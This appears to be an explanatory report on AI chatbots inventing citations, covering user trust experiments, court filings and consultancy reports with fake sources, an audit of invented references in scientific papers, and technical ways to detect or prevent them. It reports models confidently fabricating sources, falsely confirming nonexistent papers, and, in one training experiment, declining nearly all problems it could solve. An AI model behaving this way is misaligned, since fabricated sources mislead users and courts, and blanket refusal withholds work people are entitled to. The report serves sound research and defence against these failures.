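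Some participants checked every answer and others checked none. Whether they checked depended mainly on attitudes they already had, such as their general trust in chatbots, and much less on the answer. Checking can't make trust well placed if people check right answers as often as wrong ones. But readers have little evidence for deciding which answers to check, because a wrong answer can look like a right one. In the Tow Center's test, for example, ChatGPT rarely expressed doubt even when it was wrong.

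Half of the participants got a version of the chatbot that opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. These participants agreed with its wrong answers more often than the others did.

People who consulted another AI tool were more likely to answer correctly, but people who searched the web were not. This doesn't show that web searches are useless, because Yazan and colleagues chose each wrong answer for being the most common misleading one in search results, so a quick search could easily seem to confirm it. A second chatbot may also be a poor way to check for invented sources. In *GhostCite* (2026), Xu and others' study of invented citations, 13 models judged whether 100 references were valid and were right 38% of the time on average, which is worse than chance. Those were 2025 models, and their web search may not have worked fully in the test.

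Other experiments had mixed results on whether less checking does harm. Yazan and colleagues describe one by Kim and others in which people who answered medical questions with an AI system checked other sources less and did worse than people without one. In another, by Kaiser and others, ChatGPT users visited fewer websites than Google users but were just as good at choosing the best option. Relying on an answer does no harm when the answer is right, so these results probably depend heavily on how accurate the AI was.

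### False answers that suit the reader

In *The Chat-Chamber Effect*, Jacob, Kerrigan and Bastos (2025) asked 114 people in India and Ireland to find out which elected politicians were openly LGBTQIA+. About half used ChatGPT 3.5, and the rest used Google. In India, ChatGPT gave 3 correct answers out of 25 about state legislators and none out of 25 about village councils. Google users got 24 and 21 right. ChatGPT invented some politicians and described others, who were heterosexual, as gay.

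The researchers then interviewed 23 of the participants. Few ChatGPT users had checked their answers, even though the researchers had invited them to after the task. Several found a false answer believable because it fitted what they already thought, for example that India was becoming more accepting. One believed a false claim about a politician elected in 2021 because ChatGPT's training covered that date. Another said, "I didn't validate against other sources because that would be slightly arduous."

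Jacob and colleagues call this the "Chat-Chamber" effect, in which a chatbot gives people false information that suits their views and they accept it without checking. The interviews show that people do this, but not that they skipped checking because they agreed with the answers. Most of those interviewed were young, educated and sympathetic to the subject, so the study had no comparison group that would have found the same answers unwelcome. The researchers also told ChatGPT users not to use any other service during the task. Convenience could explain much of the result, since participants repeatedly praised ChatGPT for giving one clear answer.

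Google users in this study had to compare several websites to find an answer, so they did some checking along the way. They found this tiring and were less confident in their answers than the ChatGPT 3.5 users, although they were much more accurate. But ChatGPT 3.5 had no web search, and a current chatbot with links would probably have given far fewer wrong answers.

### What researchers say they check

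Even researchers, who publish references under their own names, don't always check them. *GhostCite* reports a survey with 94 valid responses, mostly from people in AI and computer security. Of the 75 respondents who used AI tools, 86.7% said they verify references from those tools even when every detail looks correct. But 41.5% of all respondents had copied a reference from the internet in BibTeX, a standard bibliography format, without checking its content.

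These answers conflict less than they seem to. The 41.5% consists of 27.7% who said they did this rarely and 13.8% who said they did it often. The question also covered references from any website, and most respondents normally got theirs from Google Scholar. Someone could sensibly check everything a chatbot supplies and still copy an entry from Google Scholar.

The paper suggests that respondents overstated their diligence, which is likely in any survey like this. Three people said they often copied entries without checking them, but also said they meticulously verified every field. The researchers excluded these three as inconsistent, which was reasonable for data quality but removed the clearest cases of exaggeration.

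Researchers check other people's references less. Of the 30 respondents who had recently reviewed papers for leading conferences and answered these questions, 7 said they checked the reference section carefully, 18 skimmed it and 5 didn't look at it. Only 6 had ever suspected a submission of containing fake references. An author therefore can't assume that reviewers will catch an invented source.

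### After someone finds an invented source

A reader who discovers that a source is invented might lose trust in the answer, the tool or the publisher named in the citation. Losing trust in the answer is usually reasonable, since the claim has lost its stated support. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, a random citation no longer helped when people checked it. They rated the answer about the same as people rated answers with no citation.

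Those participants also didn't give lower ratings to the chatbot's next few answers. The researchers had expected a drop, but the experiment could have missed a modest one because participants checked only 193 answers across the valid and random groups. Participants also saw only an irrelevant address, which is less alarming than a paper that doesn't exist. One person in Jacob and colleagues' study recognised that ChatGPT had been wrong about politicians but kept trusting it, partly because it had been useful for cooking and for mental health advice.

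Continuing to use a tool after it makes an error can be sensible if the user learns where it fails. Of the 75 AI users in the *GhostCite* survey, 31 said that chatbots often or very often gave them nonexistent papers, and another 25 said they didn't use chatbots to find references. All 75 still used general chatbots for research, and nearly all used AI to polish their writing. The survey doesn't show why the 25 avoided chatbots for references. If bad experiences were the reason, their trust had become better placed, because they had stopped relying on chatbots for a task where chatbots were unreliable.

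Surveys of the public can't show whether people adjust in this way. Worldwide, a fifth of people trust answers from AI chatbots, while 37% trust the news generally (Press Gazette, 2026). Among people who already use chatbots, 44% trust the news they get from them, according to NewscastStudio's *Reuters Institute releases 2026 Digital News Report* (2026). Good experiences may have raised users' trust, but the share would also be higher if people who found errors had stopped using chatbots and were no longer counted as users.

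A publisher can lose trust without having made a mistake. Someone who follows an invented link to a broadcaster's site may think the broadcaster deleted the story, as NRK feared in the EBU's test. False claims credited to a publisher by name are probably more damaging, because readers see the name beside the claim and few open the link that would show the publisher didn't make it.

None of the experiments above measured whom readers blamed for false answers. Researchers could show people the same false answer with and without a newspaper's name, reveal the error, and ask how much they trust the answer, the chatbot and the newspaper. The results might depend on whether people know that a model can generate a link itself instead of taking it from search results.

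### When people doubt real sources

Too much distrust also causes problems. Some participants in Yazan and colleagues' study checked every answer because they wrongly assumed the questions were too hard for the chatbot. This only wasted their time, but the paper describes earlier research in which people with low trust in automation rejected correct information.

Treating every broken link as proof of invention is a similar mistake. Many dead links once led to real pages, including most of those from OpenAI's deep research agent in Rao and colleagues' test. When an AI tool gives a reference with a broken link or DOI, 32% of the AI users in the *GhostCite* survey assume that the reference is hallucinated and discard it. Another 60% assume that the paper exists and look for it themselves, which is better as long as they drop the reference if they can't find it.

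The wider worry is that people who know AI invents sources will have an easy excuse to dismiss real ones they dislike. Trust in news is at its lowest since the Reuters Institute began measuring it in 2015, according to the institute's *Platforms overtake publishers to become the leading sources of news globally* (2026). Chatbots are unlikely to be the main cause, because only 1% of people call them their main source of news. The surveys also don't cover whether people have dismissed a real article because they thought AI had made it up, so this worry is plausible but untested.

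Some people who doubt a news source now ask a chatbot about it. The Reuters Institute found that about a third of people who use chatbots for news say they do so to evaluate sources. It also found that this use ranks higher in places with less press freedom or less trust in news, such as Hong Kong and Turkey. A chatbot that searches could help by finding the original article, but it could also wrongly confirm that a source exists, as the free version of ChatGPT did when Tay asked it about a nonexistent paper.

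## Invented sources in court filings, official reports and science

When people pass on an AI answer without checking its sources, invented sources can end up in documents that others rely on. Courts have unusually good records of this because opposing lawyers look up each other's citations and judges publish their findings.

### Court filings

The first famous case was *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a personal injury claim against an airline. The claimant's lawyers had limited access to federal case law, so they used ChatGPT, which had no web search at the time. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, their filing cited at least six court decisions that didn't exist. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the decisions, the claimant's lawyers submitted what they said were copies, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, partly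 because they had defended the fake decisions instead of promptly correcting the record.

*AI Hallucination Cases* is a public database kept by Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist. It lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-generated falsehoods, plus a few in which AI use was only alleged. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that it contained 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) notes that most involve people representing themselves. In October, Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted 587 American entries involving lawyers, of which only 116 recorded a professional sanction.

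Charlotin told Robert that he didn't think there were that many cases, all things considered. The total is small compared with the number of documents courts receive. But it leaves out fake citations that nobody noticed or that no judge wrote about, so it is a minimum and can't be used to calculate a rate.

New cases seem to be declining, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin largely credits better AI models. He may be right, but the recent figures are incomplete because he often learns of decisions late. On 17 May the database listed 1,455 cases. Judging by the current figures, courts had decided about 1,630 by then, assuming second-quarter decisions were evenly spread. About 175 were therefore missing, which is about three times the drop from the second quarter to the third. Decisions also come long after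 the filings they concern, so even a real decline would be weak evidence about the newest models.

In November 2024, a lawyer filed a brief in *Doiban v. Oregon Liquor & Cannabis Commission* that cited at least 15 nonexistent cases and contained at least nine invented quotations. The Oregon Court of Appeals fined him $10,000 about 16 months later, in March 2026, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *$10K Fine for Lawyer Who Filed Brief Apparently Containing Many Hallucinations* (2026). An earlier Oregon decision had set fines of $500 per false citation and $1,000 per false quotation, which would have totaled $16,500. The court capped the fine at $10,000, partly because he had filed his explanation before the earlier decision came out.

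The lawyer said his staff had first used Westlaw and Lexis, two commercial databases of case law, and found little. They then searched the web, followed a link to what looked like a legal analysis of Oregon cases, and copied its citations and some of its wording. Nobody looked up the citations in Westlaw or Lexis, and he could not find the page again. The court accepted this account when it set the fine, without necessarily finding it true. If the account is true, the staff may have copied an AI search answer or an ordinary web page that someone else had written with a chatbot.

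The other side checked the citations, and its lawyer emailed him about them in April 2025 and mentioned them again in a brief that month. He did nothing until the judges questioned him in November, and the court cited this silence as a reason for the fine.

He also told the court that Google's AI search will confirm many of the invented cases as real if asked. Gizmodo's *Attorney Hit With Historic Fine for Citing AI-Generated Cases* reports that his staff had asked Google and got this answer. The court's opinion includes his claim about how Google answers but doesn't mention his staff asking.

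Prosecutors have cited fake cases too. In England, the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) cited a nonexistent 2024 case, *R v J*, three times in its written reasons for continuing a prosecution, according to Rose (2026) in *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court*. The prosecutor said she had meant a 2009 decision, *R v JTB*. The High Court called her explanation "unsatisfactory" but held that the error didn't affect the outcome, because it found nothing wrong with the legal principles she had applied. In July the CPS had admitted citing AI-hallucinated cases in an extradition appeal, where the errors came to light before the hearing.

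Some filings contain invented evidence rather than invented case law. In September 2026 the New Mexico Supreme Court fined a defence lawyer $5,000 for a brief in a murder appeal that included testimony from witnesses who didn't exist. According to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*, he had given ChatGPT a computer-generated transcript and expected "a bulletproof summary". Someone had to compare the brief with the trial record to find the error, because a search of case law would not have exposed it.

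### Government and consultancy reports

In 2025 the consultancy Deloitte agreed to refund part of the A$440,000 that the Australian government had paid for a review of its system for penalising jobseekers. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, had noticed that the report credited a law professor with a book she never wrote. It also cited nonexistent academic papers and included an invented quotation from a Federal Court judgment. Deloitte published a corrected version disclosing that it had used GPT-4o, and the government said the recommendations were unchanged. In a similar case in Canada a month later, Deloitte acknowledged errors and submitted an amended report, according to AB Magazine.

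The recommendations had stayed the same, but this did not reassure Rudge. In places the new version replaced a single invented source with several real ones, which he took as a sign that the original claims hadn't been based on any particular source. The conclusions could still be right, but the first set of references gave readers no reason to think so.

The White House's "Make America Healthy Again" (MAHA) report on children's health, published in May 2025, had more than 500 citations. The news site NOTUS found that seven of the cited works didn't exist. One was a paper on adolescent anxiety credited to the epidemiologist Katherine Keyes, who said she had not written it. The White House press secretary blamed "formatting issues", though formatting errors can't explain citations to papers that nobody wrote. Officials corrected the report but said its substance was unaffected. They didn't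 confirm that anyone had used AI, but The Washington Post found that some of the report's web addresses contained a marker associated with OpenAI's tools.

In June 2026 KPMG, another consultancy, withdrew a report on businesses' use of AI published in October 2025. The report described AI projects at the bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London. All four told the Financial Times that the descriptions were wrong, according to The Next Web's *KPMG pulled its AI report*. GPTZero, which sells AI-detection software, had found the errors, and KPMG responded by opening an investigation. GPTZero benefits commercially from finding such errors, but the four organisations' denials don't depend on its software.

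*KPMG's AI report becomes an accidental demo of AI hallucinations* (Page, 2026) reports that GPTZero also concluded that only 5 of the report's 45 citations correctly pointed to their source. Of the other 40, 28 were real sources with paraphrased titles and some invented details, according to Enterprise DNA, a training company. So at most 12 of the 45 were entirely made up, and some of those may just have been too vague to check. The invented case studies seem more serious, because a company could have copied a project that never happened.

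Outsiders discovered the errors in all three reports after publication. In May 2026, EY Canada also recalled a report after an investigation claimed that up to 60% of its references were hallucinated, according to AB Magazine. Nobody knows how many other reports contain invented references because nobody has checked a representative sample, as researchers have done for scientific papers.

### Invented references in 2.5 million papers

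In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 111 million references from four collections. Three contain preprints, which are papers posted before peer review: arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computing), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities). The fourth, PubMed Central, contains published biomedical articles, and the researchers sampled 10% of them.

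They looked for references whose titles don't exist, in three stages:

1. Software searched for each title in two large catalogues, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and matched 95.1% of them.
2. A language model removed references that were probably not academic works and corrected titles that the software had extracted badly. After a second search, 1.54% remained unmatched.
3. The researchers looked up the rest in Google Scholar. They accepted a reference if Google Scholar had a clear match or showed that several papers had cited a work with that title.

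Some of the references that remain are real works that the catalogues lack or that the software misread. The researchers therefore used papers from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 as a baseline. Few of those papers can contain references invented by a language model, so their unmatched references represent ordinary error. The share was fairly stable until late 2022 and then rose sharply. In simplified form, the estimate is:

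invented share = unmatched share now − unmatched share before ChatGPT

For example, if 0.5% of references were unmatched in 2022 and 0.9% in 2025, the estimated share of invented references in 2025 would be 0.4%. Statisticians estimate heatwave deaths in a similar way, by comparing total deaths with the usual number, and neither method can identify individual cases.

| Collection | Papers | References | Invented share, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
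|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 1,465,145 | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 261,928 | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 421,698 | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (10% sample) | 374,807 | 19.2 million | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The method assumes that ordinary errors were as common after 2022 as before, which could be wrong if, for example, authors now cite more very recent papers that the catalogues haven't added yet. But to explain the rise, a change like that would have to affect four collections that differ in subject and in how references are extracted. The rise is also larger where authors seem to use AI more. Across arXiv's subfields, the invented share correlated at 0.44 with signs of AI writing in the abstracts. This is moderate evidence, since subfields differ in many other ways.

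The count omits some invented references because a real title with made-up authors is treated as a match, as is an invented title that several papers have cited. Zhao and colleagues therefore consider their figures a lower bound, which is reasonable if the baseline holds.

They estimate that the four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. The data end in August, so this total assumes that the trend continued through December. It averages 12,244 a month, slightly less than the 12,738 estimated for August, so it doesn't seem to depend on further growth. Nearly two thirds of the August figure comes from PubMed Central, apparently scaled up from the 10% sample. SSRN's August figure of 767 invented references looks too low, possibly because its data for that month were incomplete. At a rate of 1.91%, it implies about 40,000 references in total, roughly a tenth of SSRN's monthly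 average if its data cover the same period as arXiv's.

The invented references are spread across many papers, with few in each. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to 10% of references were unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1. Most authors therefore probably accepted a few bad suggestions rather than generating whole reference lists. SSRN is a partial exception, where these shares rose by 7.4 and 2.0 points.

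Papers with invented references tend to come from small teams and less experienced authors. On arXiv, their last authors, who are often the senior researchers, had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than those of comparable papers. By 2025 their output had largely caught up. Zhao and colleagues suggest that language models helped them write more. Some of the increase would probably have happened anyway, because researchers who are new to a field often publish more a few years later.

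Invented references also credit the wrong people. When an invented arXiv reference named a real researcher, that person had on average 69% more publications and 58% more citations than researchers named in comparable real references. Men received slightly more of the false credit than expected. The skew toward prominent researchers fits the explanation that models build references from names that appear often in their training data.

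### Moderators and journals

arXiv's moderators decide which submissions to post. Zhao and colleagues examined 30,981 manuscripts that they rejected, and the invented share in those reached 2.2% by August 2025, about 4.5 times the share in accepted papers. Even so, an estimated 78.8% of the invented references were in papers that the moderators accepted. arXiv doesn't ask moderators to audit reference lists, so they presumably caught the rest mostly by rejecting manuscripts for other faults. The figure doesn't show how well a deliberate check would work.

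The researchers also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions in PubMed Central. They report that 85.3% of the hallucinated references survived editing and peer review. This figure may be too high if it includes every unmatched reference, because some of those are real works that are hard to find, and journals had no reason to remove them.

A journal's prestige gives readers limited protection from invented references. In PubMed Central, the 10% of journals with the highest impact had the lowest rate of invented references, and the 10% with the lowest impact had the highest. Among the other journals, the rate varied from 0.11% to 0.24% with no clear pattern.

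Smaller audits have identified individual papers. In *GhostCite*, Xu and others found invalid or fabricated citations in 604 of 56,381 papers from leading AI and computer security venues, or about 1%. Zhao and colleagues also cite GPTZero's reports on two machine-learning conferences and a study by Sakai and others that found about 300 papers with hallucinated references at computational linguistics conferences. Editors can use these audits to find references that need correcting, but the audits cover fields where AI use is especially high. The baseline method covers far more of science but does not identify individual papers.

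### Did AI search cause the rise?

The steepest rise began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the delay may reflect the arrival of AI search and research agents, which find citations on the live web. They didn't test this, and there are three reasons to doubt it.

The new AI search products are unlikely to have started the rise. OpenAI launched ChatGPT's search feature at the end of October 2024, and Google and OpenAI released their deep research agents over the next few months. The papers that appeared in mid-2024 were already finished by then. AI search could still be a cause, because some earlier products, including Microsoft's Bing chatbot and paid versions of ChatGPT, could search the web.

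Search also makes invention less common in each answer, as direct tests of AI systems have found. The number of invented references in papers depends on two quantities:

invented references = references taken from AI × share of them that are invented

If search reduced the share of AI-supplied references that are invented from 40% to 5%, authors would have to take eight times as many references from AI for the number of invented ones to stay the same. They may have done so, especially if links made the references look trustworthy. In that case, search would have made each reference less likely to be invented but still contributed to the problem by encouraging people to rely on AI.

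Finally, the method excludes many of the errors that search would be most likely to spread. A search tool can retrieve an invented paper that already appears in other papers' reference lists, but the researchers count a title as real if Google Scholar shows that several papers have cited it.

A change in how authors used chatbots would explain the timing at least as well. Many may have started by asking for help with wording and only later asked for whole passages with references. OpenAI also made GPT-4o available to free users in May 2024, which gave more people a capable model. Neither explanation has direct evidence. Researchers could learn more by asking the affected papers' authors which tools they used, or by checking reference lists for the tracking codes that some AI search products add to links.

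### How often the tool is known

Zhao and colleagues had no record of which tools the authors used, and court decisions are only somewhat more informative. By Vaquill's count, Charlotin's database names a tool in 117 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers. It lists the tool as "Implied" in 321 and "Unidentified" in 145. A Stanford CIS analysis of 114 American cases involving lawyers also found that most didn't specify the tool, and Social Science Space reports the same for cases up to mid-December 2025.

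Of the 117 entries that name a tool, about 57 mention ChatGPT or a GPT model, 14 Claude, 6 Copilot, 5 Gemini and 3 Perplexity. Between 30 and 40 mention a product sold to lawyers. These counts can't establish which tools are more reliable, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with each one. ChatGPT may lead simply because it has the most users. A news report in Zeta nevertheless suggests from such data that specialised legal tools are more reliable.

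Even when the tool is known, the record often doesn't show whether it searched the web.

| Case | Tool | Did it search the web? |
|---|---|---|
| *Mata v. Avianca* | ChatGPT | No |
| *Doiban* | Unknown | The citations came from a web search, according to the lawyer |
| CPS, *R v J* | The court didn't say | Reportedly |
| New Mexico murder appeal | ChatGPT | Unknown; the lawyer supplied a transcript |
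| Deloitte, Australia | GPT-4o | Unknown |
| MAHA report | Unconfirmed, but some links point to OpenAI | Unknown |
| KPMG report | Unknown | Suspected |

The evidence for search in the CPS case is a Guardian report, quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026), that the newspaper "understands" the reference came from an AI response during an internet search. The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report* considers careless use of AI search a possible cause because the citations were sloppy, but a chatbot without search could have produced similar ones. In *Powell v. Employment Department* (2026), an Oregon appeals court more definitely attributed the fabricated authorities to a party's reliance on "online search engines and AI", according to a notice from Oregon Courts, but this doesn't show which of the two produced them.

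These cases are therefore good evidence that invented sources reach important documents, but poor evidence about AI search in particular.

### How an invented reference gains a record

An invented reference can become harder to recognise once someone publishes it. If an author cites a paper that a chatbot invented, Google Scholar may list it, as it did with Tay's nonexistent paper. Another author, or a chatbot with web search, then finds the entry and treats the paper as real. If the second author cites it too, the entry shows another citation and looks more convincing to the next person.

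Researchers have documented several parts of this loop. Zhao and colleagues found references that they couldn't connect to any real publication but that Google Scholar already listed from other papers. The share of these references has risen steeply since 2024 in all four collections. Tay's test of ChatGPT showed that a search tool can mistake such a listing for a real paper.

It is less clear how much of the growth comes from copying. Two authors can receive the same invented reference independently, because models often repeat their inventions, as they do with the names of nonexistent software packages. Small details could help distinguish the two explanations. Copied references would usually have the same invented page numbers, while separate chatbot answers might give the same title but different page numbers.

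The litigants in *Aldridge v. Tussing*, an Oregon case, blamed a service called "LegalAI" for nonexistent cases in their petition. Less than 12 hours after acknowledging the problem, they filed a document with more fabrications, according to the State of Oregon. They said they had relied partly on Google Scholar in their review. It is unclear from the state's account whether Google Scholar listed the fake cases or the litigants used it badly.

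Fake cases can also end up in real court decisions, because a judge who rejects them may print their names. Legal databases have had to decide how to represent these cases, as UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) discusses. An AI search tool could find a fake case's name in a decision and miss that the judge had called it fake. This might explain why Google's AI confirmed the cases in *Doiban*, if the lawyer's report is accurate, but the model could also have just repeated the question's premise.

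In the most complete documented loop, Metehan Yesilyurt had a model invent statistics for his website, and they appeared in an academic paper and in ChatGPT's answers. However, he published them as an experiment, and on a much larger scale than an author who cites one bad reference.

Other warnings are still predictions. GPTZero's chief executive, Edward Tian, said that error-filled reports from large consultancies "poison the well of information", according to International Accounting Bulletin. He expects people and AI systems to repeat the errors as "secondary hallucinations". This is plausible because KPMG's report was online for about eight months, but there seems to be no published example of another organisation repeating its false case studies.

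Zhao and colleagues also warn that future models will learn today's invented references, because developers train models on open-access papers. The effect is probably small for an invention that appears in one paper, since models rarely memorise the details of a reference they have seen only once. It could be larger for Tay's nonexistent paper, which has 43 citations, more than many real papers.

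## Ways to prevent and catch invented sources

To keep invented sources out of answers, developers can train a model to admit that it found nothing, restrict the links it may give, and check its links before the user sees them. Editors, judges and readers have to catch any invented sources that still end up in answers, court filings or reference lists.

### Letting a model say it found nothing

Models guess partly because most tests give no credit for "I don't know", so Kalai and colleagues want the main tests to penalise confident errors more than admissions of uncertainty. The drawback is that models would leave more questions unanswered. On SimpleQA, GPT-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52% of the questions, compared with 1% for the older o4-mini. Per 100 questions, the newer model gave two fewer right answers and 49 fewer wrong ones. That is a very good tradeoff, although the two models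 also differ in other ways.

Some tests now use this kind of scoring. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall, deducts points for wrong answers but not for declining. Claude Fable 5.2 leads, with 79% of questions answered correctly and a net score of 67. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, it answers about 12% of questions wrong. That means that when it doesn't give the right answer, it gives a wrong one more than half the time instead of declining. Gemini 4 Carbon does so only 4% of the time. A low rate doesn't make a model useful, though. A model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%, and LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, 8%.

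Developers can also penalise errors during training, but a model may respond to a high penalty by giving up altogether. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes an experiment with a small open model on school maths problems. A right answer earned 1 point, "I don't know" earned 0, and a wrong answer cost λ points. The model started out right 70.1% of the time, so answering everything would break even when:

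0.701 − 0.299 × λ = 0

That gives a break-even penalty of about 2.34. In runs with lower penalties, the model declined only 1% to 3% of problems. At four times the break-even penalty, it declined at least 99%, including every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training. A penalty that size should make a model decline only when it is less than about 90% sure, but this model had learned to decline almost regardless of how likely it was to be right.

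*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for declining to answer significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models.

Another approach leaves the model unchanged and trains a separate component to decide which of its answers to release. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) compared such a component with a filter based on the model's own confidence in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* On trivia questions, the component released 30.9% of answers, compared with 20.2% for the filter, and 14.5% of the released answers were wrong, compared with 23.0%. Per 1,000 questions, that means about 264 right answers instead of 156, with roughly 45 wrong ones either way. But the user still gets no answer to nearly 70% of the questions.

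Whether a model declines also depends on the conversation so far. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), one model, Gemma, declined 31.9 percentage points less often when the conversation already contained a confident statement from the assistant and the evidence was neutral. A chatbot that has confidently named a dataset may therefore be less likely to admit in its next message that it can't find the dataset. Two other models declined more often under pressure from the user, but the user's message asked them to confirm a claim, and the researchers counted a reply like "I can't confirm that" as declining.

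### Allowing only links to fetched pages

Rao and colleagues suggest restricting links to pages the system visited. The software logs each page it fetches and removes any link that isn't in the log before the user sees the answer. Alternatively, the model writes only a code for each source, as in some academic search tools.

*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) instructs its research agent to open only addresses that a search returned, not to guess or construct any, and to cite the code of a returned extract. But a model can fail to follow instructions, so the software also has to reject any code that doesn't match a returned extract.

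Anthropic's citation feature can only point to documents the developer supplied. It can't cite scanned PDFs without extractable text, which rules out many archive records. It also doesn't work with Anthropic's option for returning answers in a fixed data format, so a developer who needs that format has to handle citations another way, perhaps by letting the model write them as ordinary text.

Deleting every link that matches no search result would also remove many good ones. In the donated ChatGPT conversations, this rule would have removed about 90 working links for each one that was probably invented. The system would do better to fetch an unmatched address first and keep the link if the page opens and is relevant.

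Allowing citations only to addresses in the system's log of fetched pages rules out invented addresses, because the log contains only addresses that returned a page. The model can still cite a fetched page for a claim the page doesn't contain, or invent the name of a dataset in its prose. It can also cite a harmful page, such as a scammer's site, if a search returned that page and the system opened it.

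Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, show that AI systems can make many errors even after retrieving their sources. They tested three open-source deep research systems, in which some agents search and take notes and another assembles the final report. They compared a sample of sentences with the material each agent had received. Agents that summarised one document at a time made mistakes in 1% to 15% of sentences. The search agent in Nvidia's AI-Q made mistakes in 62% of sentences when it summarised several documents together.

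The orchestrator introduced 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports. About 31% of its errors were statements that its material didn't support, and the rest were citation mistakes, such as leaving out a source. Two changes together raised the share of claims supported by their citations by 5%. The orchestrator was told not to use uncited information, and it received original extracts instead of another agent's notes. These figures are approximate, because a language model did the grading and matched human judges on only 76% of 50 sentences.

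### Checking links before the user sees them

A system can also test its links after writing them. Rao and colleagues built urlhealth, an 83-line program that requests each address and labels the link live if the page opens. If a link returns "not found", the program uses the Wayback Machine test to label it dead or likely hallucinated. It labels any other result unknown.

Three models answered 435 expert questions with access to the tool. GPT-5.1 and Claude could search, check links and replace bad ones as they wrote. Gemini had to write its answer first and then check the links.

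| | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-working links without the tool | 16.0% | 6.1% | 4.9% |
| Non-working links with the tool | 0.6% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Links the tool couldn't classify | 19.7% | 10.3% | 20.2% |

The improvement is large, but the final rates are probably too low because they leave out unclassified links. Rao and colleagues opened a sample of such links from their main test in a real browser, and 8.5% to 13.5% were dead, depending on the model. If the same shares apply here, the true rates with the tool are about 3% for GPT-5.1, 1.5% for Gemini and 2.5% for Claude. The paper also lists 2.4% of GPT-5.1's links as dead or likely hallucinated, but that count apparently includes links the model proposed and later dropped.

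Part of the improvement may come from counting different links. GPT-5.1 averaged 11.1 links per question with the tool, far fewer than in the main test, which counted every page in the search records. If the rates without the tool also came from search records, some of the non-working links may be ones no user would have seen.

The tool also depends on the model acting on its warnings. The smaller GPT-5-nano often ignored them, and 7.5% of the links in its final answers didn't work. A developer could avoid this by having the software delete flagged links itself.

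A working link may not support the claim it's cited for. A model that has to replace a dead link may choose any live page on the subject, and urlhealth would accept it. The experiment didn't measure whether the replacement pages supported the claims, so it can't show whether fixing links made the answers better sourced.

### Agreement between models

One possible check for a paper or dataset cited without a link is whether other models cite it too. Naser tested this with references that ten models had produced without web search. Naser's software matched 16.5% of the titles given by only one model to real works, compared with 87.4% of those given by two models and 95.6% of those given by three or more. (Another part of the paper gives 91.8% for exactly three.) Repetition by a single model worked nearly as well. References that appeared in at least two of three runs matched 88.9% of the time,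 compared with 28.6% for those that appeared once.

The likely reason is that models invent different references but have memorized the same real ones. However, all five models in the study of software packages invented the same 104 names. Models from the same developer may also agree because they share training data. In Naser's test, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano had by far the most similar lists. With web search, two models could agree because both retrieved the same page containing a fake reference.

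Agreement between models is also a poor test for obscure works. If three models recall works independently and each has an 80% chance of naming a famous paper, all three will name it 51% of the time. For an equally real but obscure paper that each has a 10% chance of naming, the figure is 0.1%. Naser's results suggest that models cite famous work more often. The typical confirmed reference had between 359 and about 1,130 citations, depending on the model, while typical papers in those fields had 50 to 100.

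The 16.5% figure also makes references given by only one model look worse than they are. If a model gets a real title slightly wrong, other models are unlikely to make the same mistake, so that title will usually appear only once. More than half of Naser's unmatched references were near matches, most of them probably real papers. If titles given by only one model had the same mix, about two thirds would refer to real works. Agreement between models is therefore better for deciding which references to check first than which to discard.

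Naser also trained a classifier that assesses a reference from its text alone, using 27 features such as title length and number of authors. Unmatched references had slightly fewer authors and rarely included "et al." (5%, compared with 22% of matched ones). Given one matched and one unmatched reference, the classifier rated the unmatched one as more suspicious 87.6% of the time. For models not included in its training data, the average was 83.4%.

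This is impressive for a method that needs no database, but its overall accuracy was only 79.1%. If it were equally accurate on real and invented references, then in a list of 99 real references and one invented one, it would wrongly flag about 21 of the real ones. Real works by a single author may be especially likely to be wrongly flagged.

### Reference checkers and false alarms

Reference checkers look up each reference in scholarly databases and on the web. *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes one that compares the title, authors, venue and other details with the records it finds. *Source or It Didn't Happen* (Li, Lin and Ma, 2026) describes another, CiteTracer, which adds a third verdict, "potential", for references it can't settle. Both teams compared their checkers with GPTZero's and with ordinary chatbots.

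| Test | Checker | Real references flagged as fake | Fakes caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| CiteAudit, real manuscripts | CiteAudit | 149 of 2,889 (5%) | 444 of 467 (95%) |
| | GPTZero | 1,358 of 2,889 (47%) | 338 of 467 (72%) |
| | GPT-5.2 | 1,379 of 2,889 (48%) | 366 of 467 (78%) |
| CiteTracer, altered references in PDFs | CiteTracer | 69 of 1,015 (7%) | 1,130 of 1,132 (99.8%) |
| | GPTZero | 372 of 1,001 (37%) | 757 of 1,122 (67%) |
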